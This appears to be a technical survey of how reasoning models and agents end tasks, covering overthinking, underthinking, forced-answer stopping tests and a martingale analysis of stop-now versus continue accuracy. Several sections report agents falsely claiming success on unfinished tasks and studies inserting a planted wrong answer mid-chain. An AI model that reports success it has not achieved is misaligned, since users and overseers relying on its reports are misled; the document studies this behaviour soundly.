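# How reasoning models decide a task is finished

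## The ways a model ends a task, and the ways it gets the ending wrong

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning chain, before it answers. The chain is often several thousand words long. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run a program, change a file or move a robot. A reasoning model has to end its chain and answer, and an agent has to stop acting and, in most set-ups, state whether the task is done. A model's completion judgment is its assessment, shown in what it says or does, that its task is finished. These judgments can be wrong in either direction. Some chains continue long after the answer has appeared, and others end before the model has worked an idea through. Some agents claim to have done work that they have not done, and others keep acting after the work is finished.

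### How a run ends

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is the product

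$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A reasoning model usually stops by generating a token, and no separate component decides when the chain should end. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the order for a maths problem: the problem, a marker that opens the thinking, the chain, an end-of-thinking token, and then the solution for the user. An end-of-turn token closes the solution.

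*Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) explains that the end-of-thinking token competes with every other token at each position. One of these is "Wait", which often starts another round of checking. Suppose the end-of-thinking token has a 1 per cent chance at each of 100 paragraph breaks. The chance that the chain has ended by the last of them is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. Two runs of the same model on the same question can therefore differ a good deal in length by chance alone. Training sets these probabilities, and its rewards raise or lower them.

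The end-of-thinking token makes a model start its solution even if it hasn't done any thinking. Zhang and colleagues showed this by forcing a model to write the token first. On the three easiest levels of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well this way as with its full chain of thought.

Brown and colleagues use one maths question to show what "having the answer" can mean. The question was about a pie chart, and the right answer was 107 degrees. They let Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write its whole chain, then cut copies of the chain at successive points. To each copy they added the end-of-thinking token and a request for a final answer. The answer the model gives after such a cut is a forced answer. The forced answer was 107 at 1,235 tokens, 106 at a later cut, and 107 at every cut from 1,573 tokens to the end of the chain.

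*ESTAR* (2026) defines a stopping point as safe if the forced answer there equals the forced answer at the end of the chain. By that definition, the model could have stopped at 1,235 tokens. Brown and colleagues also require the forced answer to match the final one at every later sampled cut, which moves the stopping point to 1,573 tokens. Both definitions require the finished chain. At token 1,235, the model has only the preceding text, which doesn't guarantee that the next paragraph won't overturn the result. A consistently wrong answer also passes both tests, since neither checks whether the answer is correct.

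An agent ends its run by taking an action. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) places agents in simulated houses and gives them instructions such as turning on a lamp. At each step the agent receives one first-person image and writes one action. In a good run, the agent might walk towards the lamp, click on it with the intent "activate", see a lit lamp in the next image, and call an action named "report" with the status "success" and a line of justification. No message confirms that the click worked. The report is also the only way the agent itself can end the episode. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tool for robot manipulation, called "done", which carries a written report and a true-or-false claim of success. Many coding assistants have no such tool, and their runs end when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call.

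External limits can also end a run. Reasoning tests cap the number of tokens. Agent tests cap steps, tool calls or time, and Chen and colleagues also end an episode after too many malformed actions. These limits can lower a model's score by cutting off runs that might have produced a correct answer. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 93.9 per cent on MATH-500 when Brown and colleagues counted every unclosed chain as wrong, and 95.2 per cent when they forced an answer from the runs that had hit the cap.

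The effect can be far larger for agents. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim of success or failure in 70 of its 75 attempts in CodeActionBench, and 69 of those ended at a budget limit. Lyu and colleagues record such attempts separately because a forced ending doesn't show whether the agent thought it was finished. Chen and colleagues score them as failures, even when the agent has done what was asked, such as turning on a lamp. Scoring them as failures can penalize an agent for a tight budget, but recording them separately can excuse an agent that would never have reported at all.

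### Four outcomes

A verifier is a program that checks the result of an agent's run independently of what the agent says about it. With a verifier, every run has a record of both whether the agent reached the goal and whether it claimed to.

| | Agent claims completion | Agent does not claim completion |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal reached** | Correct success report | Missed stop: the agent keeps acting, or never reports |
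| **Goal not reached** | False completion claim | Honest failure report, if the agent says that it has not succeeded |

Studies also call the false completion claim a false success, a false report or an overclaim. Of the possible outcomes, it matters most to a user who relies on the agent's word. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) sorts 1,730 failed customer-service runs into 36 per cent false success, 44 per cent honest failure and 20 per cent ambiguous. Honest failures are common enough here to justify a separate category. An agent that accurately reports a failure has judged its work correctly, though it has not done the job. Chen and colleagues include this distinction in their matching rule, which counts a report of "fail" as correct whenever the goal is unmet.

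The right-hand column covers more varied cases than the table suggests. An agent may complete a task and then report failure, which Lyu and colleagues call an underclaim. This belongs in the upper cell only in the sense that the agent did not claim completion. The lower cell also includes runs that hit a limit and ended without a report. A premature stop, in which an agent quits before reaching the goal even though it could have continued, belongs in the left column if the agent claims success and in the right column if it does not.

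Ordinary benchmarks don't distinguish between these ways of ending a task. Suppose an agent switches on a lamp as instructed, then moves on without issuing a stop action. It gets full marks if the benchmark scores only the final state of the world, but if the benchmark also requires a stop action, it gets zero, the same score as an agent that never found the lamp.

### Overthinking and underthinking

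The vocabulary for reasoning chains is older than most of the agent work and came largely from one group at Tencent AI Lab. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024) described "overthinking" in models built like OpenAI's o1, which had made long reasoning chains well known that year. In the paper's example, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, gave 13 solutions to the sum in the title in one response. The first was correct and took 39 of the response's 901 tokens, or 4.3 per cent. The others restated the fact, counted objects, subtracted to check, and converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals.

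They used "overthinking" to mean spending too much computation on simple problems for little benefit. Later papers have stretched the term. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) starts by defining it by output length, while *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), applies it to reasoning so long that performance suffers. Findings about wasted computation do not carry over to worse performance, or the reverse. The term is best reserved for reasoning that continues after the answer is available, whether or not it does harm. Overthinking is harmful when the continued reasoning replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. This happened briefly in the pie-chart chain, at the cut where 107 became 106, before the chain recovered.

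The term "underthinking" followed in January 2025, when *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues) used it for the habit of dropping a promising line of reasoning too early. In the paper's leading example, QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 lines of thought on one problem. The first, complete after 411 tokens, could have led to the right answer, but the model abandoned it, wrote about 7,270 more tokens and finished with a guess. The term now also covers a chain of reasoning that ends before the model has worked the problem through.

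A model can therefore underthink even when its chain is long. The models that Wang and colleagues tested used on average 225 per cent more tokens in wrong responses than in right ones, because they kept changing course. Hu and colleagues count this behaviour, in which a model tries many candidate solutions and explores none far enough, as a form of overthinking. Choosing between the two labels requires judging whether the answer was already available or whether an abandoned line of reasoning would have led to it, which a token count cannot show.

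### Recognising, stopping, reporting

In the lamp example, the agent turns on the lamp as asked, but then keeps exploring the house until it runs out of steps. Chen, Fang and colleagues offer this as a case of failed recognition, in which the agent makes the requested change but doesn't register it.

The same walk through the house could have another cause. The agent might recognise that the lamp is lit but still produce another movement command, because that recognition isn't connected strongly enough to the report action. In that case, it has recognised the state of the work but failed to stop. Or suppose the click missed, and the agent sees in the next image that the lamp is dark but reports "success" anyway. It has recognised the state of the work and stopped, but its report is false. To end a task well, an agent must recognise the state of the work, stop because of it, and report it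 truthfully.

A model can also fail at reporting because it uses the wrong labels. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the robotics model RoboBrain2.5-4B reached the required condition in 94.4 per cent of its state-checking episodes but scored zero on the reports. The task called for the labels "on", "off", "open" or "closed", and the model only ever wrote "success" or "fail". Its score is therefore not evidence that it couldn't tell whether a lamp was on or off.

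The ability to recognise that a task is finished is hard to distinguish from the ability to stop by watching a model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues found many claims of success from agents that had made no progress, and they leave open whether the agents misjudged the scene or reported success as a default way out. For reasoning chains, there is some evidence that the two abilities are separate. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a model's internal states carry a signal of whether an answer is correct, but the model makes poor use of that signal to cut its checking short. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, go further and argue that models already have a sense of when to stop, which ordinary sampling hides. They searched over several partial chains at once and kept those to which the model gave the highest average probability.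 The surviving chains were short and accurate, and the end-of-thinking token ranked at the top of the candidates when it appeared. This shows that the model can produce good short chains, but it is weaker evidence that a model halfway through an ordinary long chain recognises that it has finished.

### What greater capability might change

A more capable model generally understands the world and its task better. Whether its learned sense of when a task is done also improves is a separate question with three plausible answers.

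A model that understands its task better might also be better at recognizing when it is finished. A model that reads images well should notice that the lamp is lit, and one that understands a proof should see when nothing remains to be shown. If so, missed stops should become rarer among runs that reach the goal, and false claims of success rarer among runs that fail. In reasoning chains, the stretch between the point where the answer settles and the end-of-thinking token should shrink. Models have to be compared on successes and failures separately, because raw counts mislead. An agent that fails 50 tasks in 100 and falsely claims success on 40 per cent of its failures makes 20 false claims. A stronger agent that fails only 10 and falsely claims success at the same rate makes 4, even though it is no better at recognizing when it has failed.

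Models might also become more capable without any change in how well they judge that a task is finished. How they end tasks would then vary with training recipe and software, and two equally skilled models could end them very differently. Chen, Fang and colleagues found such a pair. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 40.4 and 39.9 per cent of episodes, but reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1 and 17.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in reasoning chains on MATH-500, where Qwen3-8B was not substantially better than a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model at stopping soon after the first correct step. These results show that skill alone does not ensure that a model ends its tasks well, but two agents and a few small models are too few to rule out a trend across the field.

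The remaining possibility is that a more capable model finds more reasons to continue. It knows more ways to check a result, more exceptions that might apply and more improvements that nobody asked for. Overthinking and missed stops should then increase with ability, most visibly on easy tasks, where there is least left to gain. False claims might decrease, since some of the extra checking would catch real errors. Early results give this a little support. On elementary-school problems, Chen, Xu and colleagues counted 4.5 solutions per response from DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 from QwQ-32B-Preview, with almost equal accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared the same two models on harder material. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate on every test set, but its wrong answers showed more underthinking than QwQ-32B-Preview's on two sets and much less on the third.

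The answer may differ across the three abilities. If more capable models are better at recognizing that they have the answer but no better at stopping, measurements of their internal states should show a clearer signal that they have it, while their reasoning chains stay as long as before.

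## How to measure whether more reasoning would help

Stopping the pie-chart chain at its first correct forced answer would not have made its final answer worse, but a second run from the same text might have ended on 106. A single run isn't enough to judge whether a model stops at the right time, because that depends on how its chain would go on average from that point.

### Stop-now accuracy and continue accuracy

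*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) compares two probabilities at the same point in a reasoning chain. Stop-now accuracy, which the paper calls "commitment", is the probability that the model's answer is correct if it is forced to answer at that point. Continue accuracy, which the paper calls "verdict", is the probability that its final answer will be correct if it goes on reasoning until it answers or runs out of tokens.

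Let $h_t$ be everything the model has written up to step $t$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Stop-now accuracy $S_t$ and continue accuracy $C_t$ are then

$$S_t = P(\text{forced answer at } t \text{ is correct} \mid h_t), \qquad C_t = P(Y = 1 \mid h_t).$$

Stopping at $t$ changes the expected accuracy by $S_t - C_t$, so it raises accuracy only when the stop-now accuracy $S_t$ is larger than $C_t$. More tokens also cost money and take time. If $S_t$ is 95 per cent and $C_t$ is 96 per cent, continuing gains one right answer per hundred chains, and a user may reasonably prefer to stop. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the expected cost of the remaining tokens from $C_t - S_t$, so stopping early can be a good decision even when more reasoning would raise accuracy.

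Both probabilities depend on how they are measured as well as on the text. The wording of the request for an answer affects $S_t$, and the sampling settings and token cap affect $C_t$.

### Why a forecast of the final answer is not enough

Many tools for monitoring a chain estimate only "continue accuracy", the probability that the chain will end correctly if the model keeps reasoning. Researchers often train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to predict whether a chain will end correctly. They train value models on the share of sampled continuations that end correctly, which estimates the same probability.

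Zhou and colleagues give an example of two chains that such a forecast cannot distinguish. Each chain has two steps and ends with a 50 per cent chance of a right answer. Halfway through, the current answer is right 75 per cent of the time in chain A and 25 per cent of the time in chain B.

| | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-now accuracy, chain A | 50% | 75% | 0% or 100% |
| Stop-now accuracy, chain B | 50% | 25% | 0% or 100% |
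| Continue accuracy, both chains | 50% | 50% | 0% or 100% |

Stopping halfway through raises accuracy by 25 points for chain A and lowers it by 25 points for chain B. The forecast is 50 per cent for both chains at the start and at the halfway point, so no rule based on the forecast alone can treat them differently.

An exact forecast of whether a chain of reasoning will end correctly cannot fall predictably over time, so harmful reasoning won't show up as a predictable decline in it. Suppose the forecast is now 50 per cent and the next paragraph will contain a check. If the check succeeds, the forecast will rise to 80 per cent, and if it fails, the forecast will drop to 20. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average of the next forecast is still 50 per cent. If the check succeeds only a quarter of the time, the average is $0.25 \times 80 + 0.75 \times 20 = 35$ per cent. But then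 only 35 per cent of such chains end correctly, so an exact forecast would already have been 35 per cent instead of 50.

The same reasoning applies at every step. In symbols,

$$E[C_{t+1} \mid h_t] = C_t.$$

Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's wealth in a fair game, which changes with every bet although the expected wealth after the next bet always equals the present wealth. Continue accuracy can also change sharply, but its expected next change is zero, whether the model tends to improve its answers or make them worse. If a model has the right answer now but will switch to a wrong one half the time, an exact forecast is already 50 per cent while the answer is still right. A forecast that falls during a particular chain means the chain is less likely to end with the right answer, but it doesn't show that the answer available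 now is any better.

The result holds for an exact forecast that uses all the text so far. A trained probe is inexact and usually doesn't use the whole text, so its predictions can drift. Zhou and colleagues tested their own probes and found that changes in the final-answer probe's predictions were about as predictable as changes in the predictions of a probe for stop-now accuracy. They could not determine whether missing information or poor fitting caused this. The proof still holds, but drift in a probe's predictions is not good evidence about the reasoning.

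### The gap equals the change still to come

Stop-now accuracy $S_t$ can rise or fall predictably. Its drift at step $t$ is the expected change over the next step, $b_t = E[S_{t+1} - S_t \mid h_t]$. The next step is expected to improve the current answer if the drift is positive and make it worse if the drift is negative.

When the chain ends, at step $\tau$, the current answer is the final answer, so $S_\tau = Y$. The changes between now and then must add up to $Y - S_t$. Averaged over all the ways the chain might continue, $Y$ becomes $C_t$, and each change becomes its expected drift. Reversing the signs gives

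$$S_t - C_t = -E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\tau-1} b_k \,\Big|\, h_t\right].$$

Stop-now accuracy minus continue accuracy therefore equals the expected remaining change in the quality of the answer, with its sign reversed. In chain A that change is −25 points, so stopping halfway gains 25. In chain B it is +25, so stopping loses 25. Because only the total change matters, a step that will probably damage the answer is still worth taking if later steps will more than repair it.

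The identity also implies that a stopping rule can gain accuracy only by stopping a chain where the remaining drift is negative. If such points are rare, even detecting them perfectly gains little. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these are standard results in probability, and comparing the value of stopping with the value of continuing is long established in optimal stopping theory. In practice, the identity lets researchers test whether more reasoning would help. They can take a fixed piece of reasoning, obtain the answer at that point, sample several fresh continuations from the same text, and compare their answers with the first one.

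### How often continuing loses a correct answer

The main experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, on MATH-500. Zhou and colleagues sampled one chain per problem with a cap of 4,096 tokens and forced an answer every 512 tokens.

In 379 chains, the model had a correct forced answer at some checkpoint up to token 2,048. The researchers sampled four new continuations from the first such checkpoint in each chain, whatever the chain's eventual answer. Forced-answer accuracy at these checkpoints was 100 per cent by selection, so any drop was a loss from continuing. The continuations ended correctly 96.4 per cent of the time, an average loss of 3.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2).

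At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. At least two continuations lost it at 13 points, and all four lost it at three of those.

The losses also recurred on the same problems. In a separate run of eight fresh chains on each of 367 harder problems, 100 of the 2,936 chains (3.4 per cent) had a correct answer by token 2,048 but a wrong one at the end. Ten problems accounted for 40 of these losses. If every problem had carried the same risk, the losses would have been spread over about 89 problems, but they occurred on 57.

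The results look very different when only chains that went wrong are considered. Twelve of the original chains had a correct answer and then lost it. When each was continued eight times from the point where it first had the answer, only 50 per cent of the continuations kept it, against 97.9 per cent for twelve matched chains that had ended correctly. At two of the twelve points, all eight continuations kept the answer, so the original failures look like bad luck, while at two others all eight lost it. Many of the losses came from unfinished reasoning. In 85 of the 96 continuations from the failed chains, the final answer had to be forced, mostly because the tokens had run out. A model that was rechecking a correct answer when it reached the cap may have needed more tokens to return to it.

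The 3.6-point figure measures only the harm from further reasoning, not its average effect, because every starting answer was right. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, includes a comparison that also covers corrections. On 387 questions, the model reasoned until its forced answer had been the same at four paragraph breaks in a row, whether that answer was right or wrong. Returning the settled answer at that point lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model continue. Ending the thinking there and letting the model write out its answer lowered accuracy by 3.9 points (interval 0.5 to 7.3), with the greatest loss where the settled answer was wrong. On average, then, the later reasoning corrected more answers than it spoiled. Both ways of stopping began from exactly the same text, so the gap between the two losses also shows how much stop-now accuracy depends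 on how the answer is obtained.

### A wrong hint in the middle of a chain

The two probabilities differ much more after a deliberate disturbance. At 90 of the 379 points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to admit an error and give a specific wrong answer. When possible, they used a wrong answer the model had given to that problem in another run.

When forced to answer immediately after the hint, the model was correct only 32.2 per cent of the time and gave the inserted wrong answer 64.4 per cent of the time. When it was free to continue, its final answer was correct 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent from the same points without the hint. It finished on the inserted answer in only 5 per cent of continuations.

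Stop-now accuracy had fallen to about 61 points below continue accuracy, so continuing was clearly the better choice. A rule that stops when the current answer looks settled could have accepted the planted answer. A forecast of the final answer would hardly have changed, so it would not have revealed the drop in the current answer's accuracy. Inserted text that said only that an earlier step was mistaken, without naming another answer, had little effect on either measure, and the forced answer was still correct 91.7 per cent of the time.

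The hint tests whether the model recovers from an error that someone else put into the chain. It doesn't show that the model would recover as well from its own errors, and the problems on which the model repeatedly lost its answer suggest that sometimes it would not.

### Why accuracy can fall while answers improve

Much of the case against long reasoning rests on plots of accuracy against reasoning length. Hu and colleagues report that many studies find accuracy rises with length, peaks and then falls. *Know When to Stop* (2026) gives a typical interpretation of such a plot. In 960 chains from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on competition problems, accuracy fell steadily as chains got longer, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the extra computation was "largely unproductive".

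The problem with this reading is that the average at each length covers a different set of chains. Easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, which leaves the harder ones. Suppose 100 chains are still running at 2,000 tokens, and 60 of them have a correct forced answer. By 3,000 tokens, 40 chains have finished, 36 of which were correct at 2,000. Of the 60 still running, 24 were correct at 2,000. By 3,000, five of these 60 have gone from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, so 27 are now correct.

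Accuracy among running chains has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent, even though the chains that kept reasoning improved from 40 to 45 per cent. Accuracy fell by 20 points because the more accurate chains stopped and were no longer counted, and rose by 5 points because the remaining chains improved, for a net fall of 15 points.

This split works for any such curve. Let $A_T$ be 1 if the forced answer at budget $T$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $M(T)$ be the average of $A_T$ over the chains still running at $T$. For a later budget $T'$, adding and subtracting the earlier accuracy of the chains that will still be running at $T'$ gives

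$$M(T') - M(T) = \underbrace{E[A_{T'} - A_T \mid \text{running at } T']}_{\text{change within chains}} + \underbrace{E[A_T \mid \text{running at } T'] - E[A_T \mid \text{running at } T]}_{\text{change in which chains remain}}.$$

Only the change within chains shows how more reasoning affects answers. Statisticians call the other part survivorship, where the average shifts because some chains have left the group.

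Zhou and colleagues applied the split to six reasoning models built on Qwen, Llama and Phi base models. The table gives the percentage-point changes from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, except in the last row, which covers 4,096 to 16,384. The problems come from MATH-500 unless the row names OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems.

| Model and setting | Accuracy among running chains | Change within chains (95% interval) | Change in which chains remain |
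|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 (+2.1 to +14.5) | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 (+12.6 to +27.9) | −24.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 (+1.6 to +13.7) | −10.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 (+9.3 to +24.1) | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 (+1.8 to +16.6) | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 (+5.6 to +11.9) | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 (+3.1 to +11.8) | −11.7 |
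| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 16,384-token cap | −28.6 | +7.9 (−4.4 to +21.8) | −36.5 |

In every row, the chains still reasoning improved on average. Where the curve fell, it fell because finished chains dropped out. The curve for Qwen3.5-2B didn't fall. But the improvements faded as the budget ran out. In the last 512 tokens before the 4,096-token cap, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers changed by −0.7 points and the 7-billion-parameter model's by +2.1, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

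Model size made no clear difference to how often a model lost an early correct answer. On the same 262 problems from the two hardest levels, the 1.5B and 7B models each did so in 9 chains. Zhou and colleagues also did a stricter count, limited to chains that had given the same correct answer at two checkpoints in a row. The 7B model's total fell from 9 to 3, while the 1.5B model's total, on a broader set of 367 problems, fell only from 10 to 8. These counts hint at a difference, since the larger model mostly lost answers it had held briefly, but they are too small to support a conclusion about size.

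Sorting chains by their natural length gives a similar result without forcing answers partway through. For the 1.5B model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every extra 512 tokens, but most of that fall came from chains that had hit the cap. Among chains that ended on their own, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points per 512 tokens for the 1.5B model and by 1.1 points for the 7B model, the latter compatible with zero. Differences in difficulty explained little of the original 9.1-point fall, since it was still 8.4 points when chains were compared only with others at the same MATH level.

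*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports a compatible result for ten reasoning models. Shorter chains are more accurate even among chains on the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot fully explain the pattern. Selection can still contribute, because a chain that starts with a wrong approach is likely to be both longer and less accurate, even if its later reasoning never turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

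Survivorship does not explain every reported decline. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) kept every problem in the average by adding "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy still fell from 55.8 to 54.9 per cent between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. This is evidence that making a model continue after it has tried to stop can reduce accuracy, but it may not apply to a model that continues on its own.

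### What an ideal stopping rule would gain

If further reasoning rarely makes correct answers wrong, stopping early cannot improve accuracy much. Zhou, Rong and Lin tested this with an ideal rule that is given the correct answer. It stops each chain at the first checkpoint where the forced answer is right, and lets the chain run to its end if there is none. No usable rule could do this, but its score is the ceiling for any rule using the same chains and checkpoints.

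The ideal rule raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 77.3 to 79.1 per cent and the 7B model's from 77.5 to 80.0 per cent. It also saved 39 per cent of the tokens. The test covered 110 chains for the smaller model and 80 for the larger, so each gain amounts to two more correct chains, and the confidence intervals for both gains extend down to zero.

Usable rules did worse, and none of the 44 versions that could be replayed on the smaller model's chains improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping once two checkpoints in a row gave the same answer cut the average chain from 2,808 tokens to 1,625, but accuracy fell from 77.3 to 65.5 per cent. An alarm the researchers had trained to detect negative drift also lowered accuracy, and did no better than cutting every chain at a fixed length that used the same number of tokens. These results are not a fair trial of every published method,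 because some use the model's token probabilities, which the stored chains did not include, and others need checkpoints much closer together than 512 tokens.

Other studies find more room for improvement. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of about 6 to 11 points on maths and science questions from an ideal choice of budget, in five other models with a cap of 32,000 tokens. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of nearly 10 points on average, mainly on tasks that combine images and text.

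A large gain from an ideal rule is only weak evidence that continuing does harm, because some of the gain can come from lucky guesses. Suppose a model is guessing, so that its forced answer has an independent 50 per cent chance of being right at each of eight checkpoints, and its final answer has the same chance. Stopping and continuing are then equally accurate, and no rule without access to the correct answer can gain anything by stopping. But the ideal rule finds at least one correct checkpoint in $1 - 0.5^8$, or 99.6 per cent, of chains, so it appears to gain almost 50 points even though continuing does no harm. A small gain is more informative, because luck can only increase the ideal rule's gain. The small gain on MATH-500 is good evidence that harmful overthinking was rare in those chains, while the larger gains elsewhere mix real losses with wavering answers in unknown proportions.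 Sampling fresh continuations from the same text would separate the two.

### Small models, mathematics and short budgets

The spacing of the checkpoints affects the results. In a set of 240 chains, checking every 1,024 or every 512 tokens found five chains that lost an early correct answer, and checking every 256 tokens found seven. More frequent checks catch correct answers that appear only briefly, so the loss rate of about 3 per cent holds only for the spacing used to measure it.

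Forcing an answer is also an intervention, so stop-now accuracy often measures an answer the model would not yet have given. When Zhou, Rong and Lin closed the thinking at 160 points without asking for a final answer, the model gave none in 69 per cent of cases and tended to resume its reasoning instead. When it did answer, its answer and the forced one were either both right or both wrong 85.7 per cent of the time.

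All of the paper's measurements come from math problems, where the final answer is short and a program can check it. The largest model tested has 8 billion parameters. For an agent, it would make sense to compare the current state of its work with the state at the end of the run, instead of comparing a forced answer with the final one. Zhou, Rong and Lin set out the mathematics for such cases but ran no experiments on them.

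Most of the chains also had at most 4,096 tokens, although complaints about overthinking usually concern much longer reasoning. When the 1.5B model's cap was raised to 16,384 tokens, the share of chains cut off fell from 44 to 11 per cent and accuracy rose from 75.7 to 80.9 per cent. At the higher cap, 3.3 per cent of chains lost an early correct answer, compared with 2.5 per cent when the same chains were cut at 4,096 tokens, and the intervals overlap widely. The estimated change within chains beyond 4,096 tokens was +7.9 points, but its interval runs from −4.4 to +21.8, so it remains unclear whether very long reasoning improves answers or slowly damages them.

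The results on harder problems don't establish how often reasoning chains lose an early correct answer. On the AIME 2024 competition, only 12 of 120 chains reached a correct answer early. None of the 12 lost it, but with so few cases the true loss rate could be as high as about 25 per cent.

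## Experiments on reasoning that continues past a correct answer

The pie-chart chain had the right answer at token 1,235 and kept going. Researchers have run the same forced-answer test on many thousands of chains to find the earliest point in each where the forced answer is correct, and to measure what follows. A model can waste most of its tokens after that point and still almost always keep the correct answer, so researchers need to measure wasted tokens and lost accuracy separately.

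### Cutting a chain

Caldarella and colleagues split a complete chain of reasoning at every line break, so each piece is roughly one step. They give the model the question with no reasoning, then with the first piece, then with the first two, and so on up to the full chain. After each partial chain, they add the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and open an answer box for the model to fill. A second, smaller model extracts the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one.

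Suppose a reasoning chain is cut at seven points, and the answers at those cuts are wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right and right. Everything after the third cut, where the first right answer appears, is overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues call this extra reasoning "verbose" because the chain ends with a right answer. They would call it "harmful" if the seventh answer were wrong. The wrong answer at the fifth cut doesn't affect the label.

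The results depend on how many answers researchers collect at each cut, as well as on the spacing of the cuts. A single answer shows that the model can give that answer at that cut, but not how likely it is to do so.

### Tokens spent after the answer

The earliest measurements came in December 2024, when Chen, Xu and colleagues had a language model divide finished responses into "solutions", each of which stated an answer. For the sum 2 plus 3, models built like o1 used 1,953 per cent more tokens than conventional models, or about twenty times as many. On three sets of maths problems, the first solution was already right in more than 92 per cent of the responses that contained a right answer anywhere. On elementary-school problems, QwQ-32B-Preview's first solution averaged 287 tokens, 38.7 per cent of the response.

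They also measured what share of each response the model had written when it first reached the right answer, and counted responses that never reached it as zero. On MATH-500, the average was 52.3 per cent for QwQ-32B-Preview and 51.0 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Both models offered more solutions on easier problems. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels and 3.0 on the two hardest, although its responses were longer on harder problems.

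These numbers show that the extra reasoning is wasteful, but they don't show that it is harmful. It may sometimes help, since in up to 8 per cent of the responses that contained a right answer, a later solution was the first to reach it.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured waste on a wider range of easy questions. Llama-4-Maverick, a model that doesn't write a reasoning chain, produced questions in 72 subject areas. The researchers kept a question only if the model gave the expected answer in all eight attempts. The overthinking half of the benchmark has 1,460 questions, including some easy maths problems that were added to this set. One example is how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. Several of the models tested can run with or without thinking.

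| Model | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Average thinking tokens | Combined score without thinking | Combined score with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 | 95.8 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 | 96.7 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 | 97.4 | 71.3 |

Thinking made all four models slightly more accurate but sharply lowered their combined scores. This score gives full credit to a right answer reached without thinking tokens, and the credit falls linearly to zero at 1,000 tokens. A low score therefore mostly reflects a long reasoning chain and isn't evidence that thinking spoiled any answers. The questions also left little room for thinking to improve accuracy, because a model without it had already answered them consistently.

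The largest Qwen3 model used no fewer tokens than the smallest, though it has more than a hundred times as many parameters. Other 2025 models used far fewer on the same questions. OpenAI's o3 averaged 235 tokens, and the company's open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 154. This suggests that training affects how soon a model stops on an easy question more than size does.

Irrelevant details can also lengthen a model's reasoning. Each extra wrong option in a multiple-choice question added about 42 thinking tokens. Asking Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their tokens by 23 per cent and left average accuracy at 96.7 per cent, which is direct evidence that the removed tokens were unnecessary.

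*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar savings on harder problems. When a model's internal states suggest that little reasoning remains, the method lowers the probability of words that start another round of checking. With this method, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 16 to 39 per cent fewer tokens on six maths tests without losing accuracy. On MATH-500, the average chain fell from 3,955 to 3,216 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.0 per cent. Skipping the thinking altogether lowered accuracy to 80.0 per cent, so only some of the tokens were unnecessary.

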